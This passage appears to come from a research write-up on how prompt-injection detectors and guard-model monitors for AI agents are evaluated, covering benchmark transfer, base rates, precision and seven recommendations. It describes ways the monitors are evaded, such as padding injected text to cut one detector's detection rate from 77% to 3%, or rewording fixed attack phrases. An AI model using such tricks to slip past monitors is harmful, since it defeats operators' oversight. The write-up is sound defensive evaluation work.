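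In the same test, the sequence detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Its training data contained no unknown tools, so its scores were unreliable when one appeared, and they rose sharply for harmless records. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely solved this problem, keeping the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%. The AUROC fell only to 0.794.

Some detectors also relied on clues that an attacker can change. In *AgentDrift*, attacked records tend to contain shorter tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the detection rate of the detector using behavior and tool counts from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

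None of the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* did better than chance on recorded AgentDojo runs of real language models (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52). The same types of detectors had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the task was learnable.

The full-text detector's nearly perfect result may not carry over to deployment, because the detector had learned differences between the templates used to write the harmful and harmless records in *AgentDrift*. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A simple search for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998, but a real attacker could use other words.

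AlignmentCheck had not been trained on either benchmark and did much better on AgentDojo, where its AUROC was about 0.93 with both language models. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 10% with Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 32% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 harmless runs. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped its results there.

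The benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools and their definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail. It also tested simple detectors and one reconstruction of a published design, not the eleven audited systems as released. Its strongest evidence is against assuming that a result on one benchmark will hold on another.

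#### Seven recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

1. report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates;
2. describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give error rates for each type of case;
3. state how many of the tools in the test were also in the training data, and include a test with many new tools;
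4. set thresholds without using test data, and train detectors to handle missing tool names;
5. include a simple text classifier to reveal easy clues, and change any clue that an attacker controls;
6. when testing on a new benchmark, also train and test on that benchmark, to check that the task is learnable;
7. hold released monitors to the same standard, including their default verdicts at a stated attack rate.

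The second recommendation would improve most guard-model benchmarks with little extra work, because evaluators already know where their test cases came from. They could also supplement these seven with the detection rate at a few low false-alarm limits, which would make detectors with different default thresholds comparable.

### How common harmful cases are

The 2% attack rate in these tests is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues considered rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower limit. They expect successful attacks to be a small and unknown share of real sessions.

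Estimates of how much chatbot traffic is unsafe vary widely. *PreAct-Bench* took its 8% base rate from collections of user conversations, and *TWGuard* modeled the unsafe share of its data set on ToxicChat's, which is roughly 7%. Annotators found that only about 0.2% of messages to a Taiwanese assistant were unsafe. These sources define harm differently and cover different users. With PolyGuard-8B's error rates from *TRACE*, precision would be 46% at a base rate of 8%, but only about 2% at 0.2%.

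The share of traffic that seeks any one kind of serious harm may be much lower. If a filter's detection rate is known, dividing its flag rate by its detection rate gives an upper limit on that share. For example, Anthropic's weapons filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. If it caught at least half of the requests it was meant to stop, those requests made up no more than 0.1% of traffic.

Companies have the traffic needed for better estimates, but they often publish only figures on flags and false alarms, as Anthropic did in its announcements and system card for its Fable models. Customers can use these figures to judge how much disruption to expect, but not how many dangerous requests get through or what share of flags are correct.

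### When a balanced test is good enough

Balanced tests are a sensible way to measure the detection rate. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an evaluator who sampled ordinary traffic would have to label about a million exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. A company may have good reasons to keep its base rate secret, or may not know it. If an evaluator publishes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, each operator can calculate precision for its own traffic without disclosing its base rate.

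Throwing away harmful test cases to imitate a realistic base rate makes the results less precise. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues threw away attacks to reach a 2% attack rate. The confidence interval for one detector's average precision was about two and a half times as wide as when they kept every attack and recalculated the result for a 2% attack rate.

But the calculation works only for thresholds at which both rates are available. A reader can calculate Qwen Guard's false-alarm rate of 46% from its recall and precision, but can't use those figures to find its detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms needs the detection rate at that limit, or the scores needed to calculate it.

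The false-alarm rate also has to be estimated closely enough for the base rate of attacks in the intended deployment, as with GPT-5.4 on *PreAct-Bench*. The full-text detector in the agent tests raised no false alarms on 825 harmless records. That result supports a lower bound on precision of 77% if 2% of sessions contain attacks, but only about 15% if 1 in 1,000 does.

The harmless cases also have to resemble the operator's traffic. If most of an operator's sessions are routine, the 39% measured on difficult agent records would be far too pessimistic. A rate measured on easy records would be too optimistic for an operator whose users often discuss attacks.

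Developers who choose a model, training method or threshold by its F1 on balanced data may also discard a version that would have worked better at a low false-alarm rate. Readers could identify the discarded version if developers published every candidate's score on every test case, instead of only two error rates for the version they kept. For most benchmarks, those scores would fit in a small file.
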